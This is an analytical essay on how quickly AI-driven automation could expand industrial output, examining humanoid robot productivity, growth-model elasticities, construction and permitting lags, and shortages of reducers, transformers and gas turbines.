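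Humanoids are also slow. At a Chinese bearing factory, Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech puts its Walker S2 at 30 to 50 per cent of a worker's productivity and is aiming for 80 per cent by 2027.

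Low speed alone would not prevent fast growth. A robot working at 40 per cent of human speed for all 168 hours a week would do the work of 1.7 full-time employees. Binder assumes about four, so robot labour would cost a little over twice as much as he expects. But in his model, even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing adds less than a year to the doubling time.

However, no humanoid is known to work anything like 168 hours a week. The dozen or so Kuavo robots logged about 1,000 hours in a year and handled 60,000 parts. If the hours are a total for all the robots, as the number of parts suggests, each one ran for only about 80 hours. City News Service reports that their average time between failures meets the required standard, but gives no figure. Geekweek's *Praca na taśmie produkcyjnej. Roboty przejmą zadania w fabryce* reports that Agility Robotics claims 65,000 hours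 of commercial use for its Digit robots. That is equivalent to one robot running nonstop for more than seven years, but it doesn't show how often the robots broke down or needed help.

Some customers are paying for humanoid robots, but the business case is unproven. Most Chinese deployments are state-funded pilots, and according to Centrum.cz, no company has publicly shown that humanoids on an assembly line pay for themselves. Renault considers human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable, but it plans to have 350 humanoids in its plants by the end of 2027. BMW is switching to a newer Figure robot at Spartanburg and planned to pilot a different humanoid in Leipzig from summer 2026.

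Unfamiliar places are harder for robots than a prepared workstation. Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of trials when the company tested its Helix 2.5 software on chores such as making beds in 30 homes new to the robots, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. These home trials may be a better guide to construction than the BMW pilot, because a building site also changes from day to day.

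### Would an AI that can do all remote work also run robots?

Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to close these gaps soon, because it would already have the skills to control a robot. He also argues that the robot would not need very good hands. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, and a robot could have tools mounted directly on its arm.

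That is good evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work, but weak evidence about speed. Binder acknowledges that operating machines by remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

His argument also depends on what counts as a remote job. If remote jobs include driving an excavator from a distance, an AI that can do all of them can by definition run robots. If they include only office work, an AI that can do them all might still not be able to run robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs, while humanoid robots take more than twice as long as a person to load a bearing part.

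How soon robots can take over physical work depends heavily on how efficiently future AI learns. According to City News Service, training a general-purpose robot model takes tens of millions of hours of data from real machine operation, and only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. The Kuavo robots needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold parts steadily, while a person can learn such a job in a day. An AI that learned physical tasks as efficiently as people do would need less data. Binder comes close to assuming such efficiency by including learning on the job in the definition of AGI. If AI continues to need huge amounts of data, robots could lag office automation by years.

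There is no good trend to extrapolate for robots. For software, researchers track the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* says there seems to be no fundamental reason why robots should progress much more slowly, but also no comparable data for them.

### Do factories need humanoids?

In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that humanoids are needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. One robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Simpler machines that each repeat one motion already make most of the movements in a modern factory.

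Drexler compares two ways of making a product that takes 1,000 motions. In one, 1,000 general-purpose robots each make whole products. In the other, each product passes along a chain of 1,000 devices that each make a single motion. If, for illustration, each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain makes ten times as many products for a hundredth of the cost, or 1,000 times as many per dollar.

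Somebody still has to design and build the chain. Drexler thinks AI will matter most here, because it could design the devices and program the machine tools that make their parts. He considers robots that can assemble one-off equipment much less important, since a factory needs such work only occasionally.

Drexler is probably right about an ordinary factory, but an industrial base that doubled every year would always be building new production lines, so one-off assembly would remain a large part of its work. Specialised machines are best suited to things made by the million, such as motors, bearings and solar panels. They would help less with foundations, blast furnaces and large machine tools. His approach reduces the number of tasks that need a flexible robot or a person, but some would remain.

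### Weak links

Many economists expect growth to stay slow because output depends on the tasks that machines do worst. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly it depends on them. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When σ is 0, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. When σ is 1, an input's share of spending stays the same however cheap it becomes. When σ is between 0 and 1, an input that becomes very cheap takes a shrinking share of spending, and adding more of it raises output little.

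*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most of the estimates it cites for substitution between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for tasks should be no higher. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent now, although computing power has grown enormously.

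Suppose AI does some tasks at no cost and without limit, and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs today, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automating all of that labour would raise output by about 19 per cent (their draft gives 18). If σ is 0.5, output would rise by 50 per cent. Both figures assume that nothing else changes, which is a strong assumption because it means that the office workers whom AI replaces do not take other jobs.

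### One task in twenty

If people always have to do 5 per cent of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output, while Binder gives a twentyfold increase. Most of the difference comes from Binder's assumption that everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

The table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, under both assumptions. The figures hold if people now do all the tasks, each task takes the same amount of labour, and machines eventually do unlimited amounts of the automated ones.

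| Tasks left to people | Do displaced workers move to them? | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | No | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | Yes | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 1 in 2 | No | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | Yes | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |

Binder's twentyfold figure assumes fixed proportions, the least favourable case, so it is a cautious estimate if workers can move into the work that can't be automated. If they can't move, fixed proportions allow no growth.

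A first doubling requires far fewer workers to change tasks. If people still have to do one task in twenty, the share of the workforce doing those tasks has to rise from 5 to 10 per cent. Even if people had to do half of all tasks, output could still double, but only once every worker had moved to those tasks. Binder adds that by the time output had grown twentyfold, engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks too.

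*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, lets the user choose between the same two extremes. By default, workers move freely to tasks that machines can't yet do, which its documentation calls a relatively aggressive assumption. In the opposite case, nobody moves, and the remaining tasks hold back growth the most. If the first doubling takes several years, people have time to retrain for work that takes weeks or months to learn, so for that work the default is much closer to what would happen.

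### What growth models predict

Formal growth models differ less in their results for full automation than their headline forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if some tasks always need people, growth slows in the long run to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Jones and Tonetti forecast slow growth because they expect the last tasks to resist automation for decades. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, it reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040, which would double output about every seven years. They estimate that machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and four-fifths by 2023, yet growth did not speed up. This is evidence that weak links, the tasks hardest to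 automate, hold back growth, although the task estimates came from asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call heroic.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovation in the model improves all tasks equally, although companies would have strong reasons to focus on the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses a related process in which machines improve by collecting data as they work. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data, so automation keeps spreading. That would favour robots, which are short of data, but the result is theoretical. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because automation may come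 earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from AI that can replace workers and ask how cheap it has to be. They hold technology fixed and let investment add AI workers as well as ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of chips and the amount of computing that might match a brain. Saving 20 per cent of output would then be enough.

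The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. If Binder's $30,000 robot replaces four workers, the cost rises to $22,500 and the required saving rate to 26–27 per cent. If the robot replaces only 1.7 workers, as it would at 40 per cent of human speed, the required rate is 34 per cent. A rate of 34 per cent is high for the United States but lower than China's investment rate. After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance that this century will bring widespread automation and growth above 30 per cent.

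The economist Daron Acemoglu's much lower forecast covers a decade of partial automation, so it can't show how fast industry could grow after full automation. He expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that decade. Aghion and Bunel changed some of his empirical assumptions and got 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities.

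### GDP and physical output can diverge

Most of these models predict GDP, which includes services that have little to do with building factories. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades are caring for a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring resembles the work of expanding an industrial base.

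Services performed by people could hold down measured growth even while factories multiplied. GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate of different products, weighted by spending on each. Suppose the output of goods doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 0.69, while services performed by people do not grow. If goods make up 30 per cent of spending, GDP grows at a rate of about 0.21. If goods become so cheap that they make up only 5 per cent, the same doubling produces GDP growth of about 0.03, roughly today's rate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that real GDP growth could even fall under full automation.

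This is less likely during the first doubling, because GDP also includes investment. If a country put half its output into factories and power plants, much of the expansion would show up in its GDP. But a forecast of slow GDP growth based on childcare and nursing is not evidence that steel or electricity output will grow slowly.

### Skills that take years to learn

The argument that people can move to the remaining tasks is weakest for skilled trades. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians and about 55,000 tool and die makers, who make the moulds, dies and fixtures that factories use to shape parts. Both trades typically take four or five years to learn. Electricians are only half a per cent of the workforce, so many other workers could be retrained. But an apprentice who started when robots took over everything else would qualify about when Binder expects energy output to double.

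Demand for some skills would also rise much faster than total output. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction has four times its present share of output and machinery has sixteen times. If the economy reached that mix by the time total output doubled, it would do eight times as much construction as now and make about 31 times as many machines. If toolmaking were not automated and the number of toolmakers had to rise in proportion to machine output, it would need about 31 times as many toolmakers.

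Training on that scale would take far longer than four years. If every experienced toolmaker taught one apprentice at a time and each apprenticeship took four years, the number of toolmakers would double every four years and reach 31 times today's level after about 20. If each taught two at a time, reaching that level would still take more than 12 years.

Partial automation would greatly shorten the time needed to train enough toolmakers. Computer-controlled machine tools already cut complicated shapes, and Drexler expects AI could usually program them without much difficulty. If machines took over nine-tenths of a toolmaker's work, leaving perhaps the final fitting and polishing, each toolmaker could do ten times as much. Industry would then need only about three times as many toolmakers as it has now. Training them would take six and a half years if each toolmaker took one apprentice, and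 about four years if each took two. AI instructors might also shorten the training.

Electricians would probably be a smaller problem. Many of them now wire houses, shops and offices, and higher pay could draw them to factories and power plants. Novices could pull cable and mount equipment under supervision, while qualified electricians made and checked the connections. The skill shortages the War Production Board reported in 1944 suggest that there would still be local delays.

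## How quickly can factories and power plants be built?

A few companies have built large factories in a year or less, but most Western factories take two years or more, and nuclear reactors have taken four to ten years. Delays this long would slow a fully automated industry's growth but not stop it. An industrial base that could double every 10 months if plants could be built instantly would double every 17 months if each plant took two years to build. The first doubling is more vulnerable to delays, particularly in the United States, where getting permits and a grid connection can take longer than construction.

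### How waiting slows growth

The earlier calculation for American factories assumed a half-year wait. To compare other waits, suppose each dollar of working capital produces *a* dollars of new capital a year after wear, and owners reinvest all of it. With a wait of L years, and K for the amount of working capital,

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

When a base grows steadily at rate g, its size L years ago was e^(−gL) times its present size, so

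g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so one has to find it by trial. With a at 0.8 per year, the results are:

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 14 months |
| One year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Two years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| Five years | 0.24 | 35 months |

Each extra year of construction time slows growth by less than the year before, because money tied up in a half-built factory misses out on less growth when everything else is growing slowly. Even with a five-year lag, the doubling time is under three years, so slow construction alone could not bring a fully automated industry back to today's growth rates.

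Lags also reduce the benefit of better technology. If AI raised a from 0.8 to 1.6, the doubling time would fall from about ten months to five with no lag, but only from 17 months to 11 with a one-year lag.

If builders spend money evenly, construction adds about half its length to the average lag between spending and production, because money spent on the foundations is tied up for much longer than money spent on the last fittings. Each month of testing adds a full month, because by then the owner has paid for the whole plant. A year of building followed by six months of testing therefore gives an average lag of 12 months, six from each stage.

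Time spent on permits before anyone buys steel adds almost nothing to L. Firms could in principle apply years ahead, but if industry doubled every year and permits took three years, officials would always have to be considering applications for seven times the existing amount of plant. At the start of an industrial explosion, few firms would have applied in time.

### Lags in the input-output model

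*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the full input-output model, with separate lags for structures and equipment. Structures and equipment have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing mix. The table shows yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets, for plants running around the clock.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
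| None | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.68 (12 months) | 0.60 (14 months) | 0.49 (17 months) |
| Five weeks | 0.75 (11 months) | 0.66 (13 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.48 (17 months) |
| Half a year | 0.64 (13 months) | 0.58 (14 months) | 0.54 (15 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |

With both lags at half a year, the model gives 0.58, almost the same as the one-line formula. A half-year wait for equipment alone slows growth slightly more than a half-year wait for buildings alone, so faster construction would solve only part of the problem. None of the doubling times exceeds 18 months, so Binder writes that the economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays.

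His main estimate assumes an average lag of six months for structures, which means buildings take about a year, not a record-breaking pace. He thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months, which would raise the growth rate from 0.66 to about 0.70. His one-month figure for equipment is much more optimistic. It has to cover transport, installation and testing, and it excludes time spent waiting for a supplier.

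In the third part of his series, Binder gives each industry its own lags. He takes the fastest building times anyone has demonstrated and assumes that robot crews work day and night with as much prefabrication as possible. He keeps some physical waits, such as the time concrete takes to harden and furnace linings take to cure. He also counts the time materials spend in production, which is now about three days for steel and 90 for advanced chips. The result is the growth rate of 0.68 that he uses as the baseline for faster production methods. The extra detail barely changes the answer, but this is a best case, and its biggest assumption is that there are no regulatory or administrative delays.

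### Tesla in Shanghai

The usual example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says it was built in 168 days and takes about six months as current best practice. But the figure counts working days, which makes it nearly eight months, and it may not be the construction time. The Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) counts 168 working days from permits to the final electrical work. Yicai Global's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up* gives the same number for the power supply alone, which included nearly 17 kilometres of new cable ducts, and counts from the formal application. Yicai Global's account is the most specific, so 168 working days is probably the time it took to connect the plant to the grid.

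Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai factory in January 2019. The factory building was completed in July, according to Caixin Global (2021), and by October the plant was producing whole cars in trials, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019). Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019) reports that the first 15 cars went to employees on 30 December, with customer deliveries due in January. Epoch AI counts eight months from ground-breaking to trial production. Counting to the first customer deliveries gives about a year.

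The later date is better for calculating growth. Tesla spent money on the building between January and July, on average nine months before the plant had cars to sell. Binder's main estimate uses six months. Using nine would lower his growth rate from 0.66 to about 0.62 and lengthen the doubling time by three or four weeks.

This was only the first phase of the factory. Yicai Global puts that phase at 16 billion yuan out of a planned 50 billion, and the plan allowed two to three years to reach 500,000 cars a year. Building in phases shortens the average lag, since the first assembly line can earn money while builders work on the next, but the whole factory took longer than the record suggests.

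Tesla's battery plant nearby was built even faster, in seven months, according to CnEVPost's *Tesla completes construction of Shanghai Megafactory, begins trial production* (2024). It began operating nine months after ground-breaking, which the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) notes was three months quicker than the car plant. The battery plant cost 1.45 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the car plant's first phase, so the shorter time may reflect the project's smaller scale rather than learning.

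### Other plants

The table compares typical times from the start of construction to operation. The figures for ordinary factories and conversions come from Epoch AI, and the others are rough ranges.

| Plant | Construction to operation | What tends to take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Factory in China | 10–12 months, 6–9 at best | Setting up the production line |
| Factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | The building and the production line |
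| Converted American car plant | 6–10 months | Replacing the production line |
| Advanced chip factory | About 3 years | Clean rooms and machine installation |
| Large solar farm | About 1 year | Permits and grid connection |
| Large gas plant | 2–3 years | Getting and installing turbines |
| Nuclear reactor | 4–10 years | Concrete and pipework to nuclear standards |
| Long high-voltage line | 2–3 years | Permits, before construction starts |
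| Mine | Over 2½ years | Exploration, before construction starts |
| Large AI data centre | 1–2 years | Power supply |

Chip factories need months of work on machines and testing after the building is finished. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC spent 22 months mostly on the building of its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, from April 2022 to the opening in February 2024, then ten more on machines and testing before volume production began that December. Its first factory in Arizona took over three and a half years. The most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup inside the factory, though its author found no single reliable source for this.

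Construction times vary most for nuclear reactors. Japan built the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four years in the 1990s, while the third at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, took ten years and entered service in 2023. Both are large light-water reactors, so most of the difference must come from organisation, experience and regulation. But even the Japanese reactor took as long as the first doubling of energy output in Binder's model, so new reactors could contribute to later doublings but hardly at all to the first.

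For long power lines, most of the delay comes before construction. Developers proposed the SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona in 2006 and started building it in 2023. China has built a line of over 3,000 kilometres in about three years.

AI data centres have some of the fastest build times. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an empty appliance factory and brought in mobile gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe started building on open land in June 2024, and OpenAI was running early work on the first servers about a year later.

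Bigger projects generally take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this will slow the growth of AI computing, because each new generation of models needs a larger data centre. The argument applies less to industry as a whole, which can double by building many plants of ordinary size at once. Epoch AI estimates that building the 20 or so very large factories needed to make 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, compared with around 8 million in the United States.

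### Permits and grid connections

Binder argues that if one American state blocked automated factories, companies would build them in another. Texas used to be that alternative for data centres. By August 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, had a queue of more than 1,800 projects, about nine-tenths of them data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* puts their combined demand at more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record load.

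On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT paused its first joint study of large projects the same day and stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency resumed permits on 16 November, eight weeks later, and soon approved one for a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid pause lasted longer. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, although the law firm Pillsbury notes that regulators had let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit. The audit report is due on 10 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports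 that Abbott has already lost an election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on data centres.

An eight-week pause matters little to a first doubling that takes four years, but a moratorium of a year or two would matter, at least for the projects it covered. Data centres make up only half a per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix, so industry could probably put them elsewhere. The same opposition to power plants, mines and steelworks would slow growth much more, and voters who object to a data centre's noise and water use would probably also object to a steelworks.

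Much of the queue is speculative. In September, ERCOT put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts of demand in its top category and excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts from the first study. Speculative requests still cause delay, because engineers have to sort them from the serious ones. The original timetable allowed eight months for the study alone, from classifying projects in August 2026 to issuing results by 9 April 2027 (the date in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*). If Yicai Global is right, Shanghai took about as long to approve and build Tesla's entire power connection. But Shanghai was dealing with one factory it badly wanted, while ERCOT had hundreds of applicants.

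### What AI could speed up before robots can build

AI that could do only cognitive work would help most before construction starts. It could produce designs, cost estimates and environmental reports in days, and help grid engineers study proposed grid connections much faster. But projects would still need permits, and the law often sets a minimum period for public comment.

A government can also slow construction deliberately. During the Texas pause, campaigners noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits for data centres. The agency responded by shutting down its automated filing system and asking for paper applications, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

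On the building site, AI could order parts in time and catch mistakes before workers pour concrete over them. The gap between Chinese and Western building times suggests a lot of room for improvement, since factories can be built in 10 to 12 months with present machinery. Planning explains only part of that gap, because China also has many experienced crews, nearby suppliers and local officials who remove obstacles. Working around the clock would take about four crews for each one now, and there are not enough skilled workers to do that everywhere at once.

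If better planning cut a two-year project to 18 months, the steady doubling time in the formula above would fall only from 17 months to about 15.5. The first doubling would shorten by more, because it takes several rounds of building. In Binder's model, a half-year average lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, so cutting the average lag by three months might save most of a year.

AI planning would speed up slow physical processes the least. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* lists several that would remain in making chip equipment if AI did all the engineering but had no robots, including grinding optics, assembling the machines and calibrating them. Builders can avoid some delays by overlapping steps. For example, concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, but a contractor can cast beams elsewhere while other crews prepare the site.

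Converting existing plants is probably the best early use of AI planning in Western countries. It avoids most of the site work and usually keeps the existing power connection. Epoch AI cites Ford's Louisville plant, which has 3 million square feet of floor space and switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A new American factory would take more than twice as long. However, the supply of suitable plants is limited, and each one stops making its old product during the conversion.

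## Which machines and components would run short first?

Precision gearboxes for joints would run short first if anyone tried to build humanoid robots by the million today. Current gearbox production would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. The shortage of large transformers and gas turbines is more serious for the industrial base as a whole, because it can't double without more electricity and buyers already wait years for this equipment. Most of that wait is time in the queue, so it would hardly affect steady growth once every industry was expanding together. But it is a sign that manufacturers have too little capacity for a fast first doubling, and this shortfall could make the first doubling take a year or two longer.

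### Gearboxes for humanoid robots

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated how many robots the world could build with the parts it already makes. The study covers humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners). Factories made about 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025. Output of wheeled robots doubles about every three and a half years, and drone output doubles a little faster.

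Epoch AI listed the parts of a fairly simple humanoid and divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs. The scarcest parts are reducers, gearboxes that slow a motor's rotation and increase its turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including six planetary reducers in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, which is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

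| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers could buy the entire world supply, although other industries need the same parts. Most other components are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras that factories now make.

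The numbers also depend on the robot's hands, which are simple in Epoch AI's example. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators (motor-and-gear units) in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Epoch AI attributes about 50 to each hand, which may be a double count, but either figure is consistent with its conclusion that complex hands could triple the need for reducers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and companies rarely publish their figures. So 500,000 is best read as a rough estimate of the limit.

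McKinsey worries more about strain-wave reducers than cycloidal ones. Epoch AI ranks them the other way round because it measures how many exist, while McKinsey considers how hard it would be to make more. Only a few firms make strain-wave reducers, which require dedicated tools, precise measuring equipment and a long customer approval process. Roller screws and six-axis force sensors have similar problems. Suppliers also have little reason to expand early, because robot makers can't yet commit to large multi-year orders.

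Epoch AI expects reducer output to grow quickly once demand is clear. The parts need micrometre accuracy, whereas computer chips need nanometre accuracy, and factories can make them without clean rooms. On present plans, output would at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, output could plausibly rise ten- to thirtyfold.

Epoch AI forecasts humanoid production in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed production. By the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers, and probably also simple hands.

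The forecast assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without advanced AI or robots that help to build robots. It is therefore probably too low for an industrial explosion, at least after the first few waves of production. Still, it is close to Binder's model of the transition, in which the United States has 20 million robots around the fourth year. If, after three years, the world was making 10 million humanoids a year and output was doubling every nine months, about 27 million would exist one year later. If it was making 5 million a year instead, there would be half as many.

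### How fast output has grown in emergencies

Epoch AI also looked at how sudden demand has affected the production of other complex goods. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand jumped. The last column gives the doubling time at the later growth rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
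| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the cases Epoch AI finds most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Epoch AI applies the same acceleration to robots. For example, drone output now grows by a factor of 1.29 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives a factor of 1.8, or a doubling every 14 months. Epoch AI concludes that output of mature robot types (arms, wheeled robots and drones) could double every 10 to 16 months after a shock. Applying both 1.4 and 2.2 to all three types gives a wider range, from 8 months for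 drones to 20 months for arms.

This is a rough method. There is no clear reason why a shock should multiply the growth factor, and the range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the largest acceleration, in rubber, and the smallest, in drones. Demand for robots that could replace most manual workers might also be a much larger shock than any of these. On the other hand, wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

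Each of these cases involves a single product, so none shows how fast an industrial base can double. American fighter output was doubling every eight months during a war in which total industrial production took about four years to double. Aircraft makers could take over car factories and draw aluminium and workers away from other products. Similarly, switching a car plant to making robots gives the economy more robots and fewer cars, but no more steel or electricity.

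Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, makes a much higher forecast that also depends on conversion. It suggests that output could reach a billion humanoids a year within five years, mainly by converting car plants, which already handle a comparable weight of material. The weight is plausible, since 90 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh about twice as much as a billion robots at 70 kilograms. Reducers would be harder to supply, because a billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times the present output of planetary reducers. Reaching that in five years would take 11 doublings, or one every five and a half months. Car plants have skilled gear makers, but they would need different machines to make small precision reducers.

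### Transformers

A transformer raises or lowers the voltage of electricity, and every power plant and large factory depends on several. The International Energy Agency surveyed leading companies for a report in early 2025 and found that buyers needed up to four years to secure a large power transformer. Average waits had almost doubled since 2021. In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* still reported waits of more than three years in some cases. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures, over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest, though these are minimums.

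Transformer manufacturers are expanding, but new plants take years. Hitachi Energy plans a $528 million factory in Gallman, Mississippi, more than twice the size of its existing plant nearby. Construction is due to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new manufacturing capacity worldwide in 2026. That could serve far less than 200 gigawatts of new power plants, because electricity passes through several transformers on its way to the user.

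Dunlop (2026) writes in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* that transformer cores need a special steel and that the mills that make it are at capacity. He cites Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, which found that American demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Demand therefore doubled about every three years, so the shortage arose from much slower growth than an industrial explosion would need.

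Europe will be competing for the same equipment. According to Chen Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*, European grid operators plan to add 2,820 power transformers by 2035, and demand will rise sharply between 2028 and 2032.

### Gas turbines

Customers ordered about 103 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before. Some large turbines now take more than five years to arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, which describes an October 2026 report from two US national laboratories and an industry association. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months.

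GE Vernova, one of the three main gas turbine manufacturers, reported that its orders and reserved production slots rose from 55 to 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026 they had reached 116 gigawatts, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

GE Vernova plans to be able to make 30 gigawatts of gas turbines a year by 2030. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, an automated news report on a talk by chief executive Scott Strazik, says the company will have installed about 80 per cent of the necessary production equipment by the end of 2027. New equipment typically takes another six to twelve months to reach its planned output. Strazik saw no need for more investment to meet present demand, although he expected that by the end of 2027 the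 company would be sold out through 2032.

Siemens Energy is cautious too. Its order backlog of €164 billion is almost four times its yearly revenue (dpa, *4,1 Milliarden*), but it aims for average revenue growth of only 12 to 14 per cent a year to 2030 (Käckenhoff and Steitz, 2026, *Siemens Energy beglückt Anleger mit mehr Dividende und Aktienrückkauf*). At 13 per cent, revenue doubles in about five years and eight months. Output may grow more slowly, since higher prices could account for part of the increase.

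Turbine production is limited partly by how hard the blades are to make. They work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need difficult castings, internal cooling channels and protective coatings. The Vanguard USA lists shortages of workers in casting, coating and repair, along with shortages of several metals. Robots with enough skill could replace the workers, but the industry would still need more foundries.

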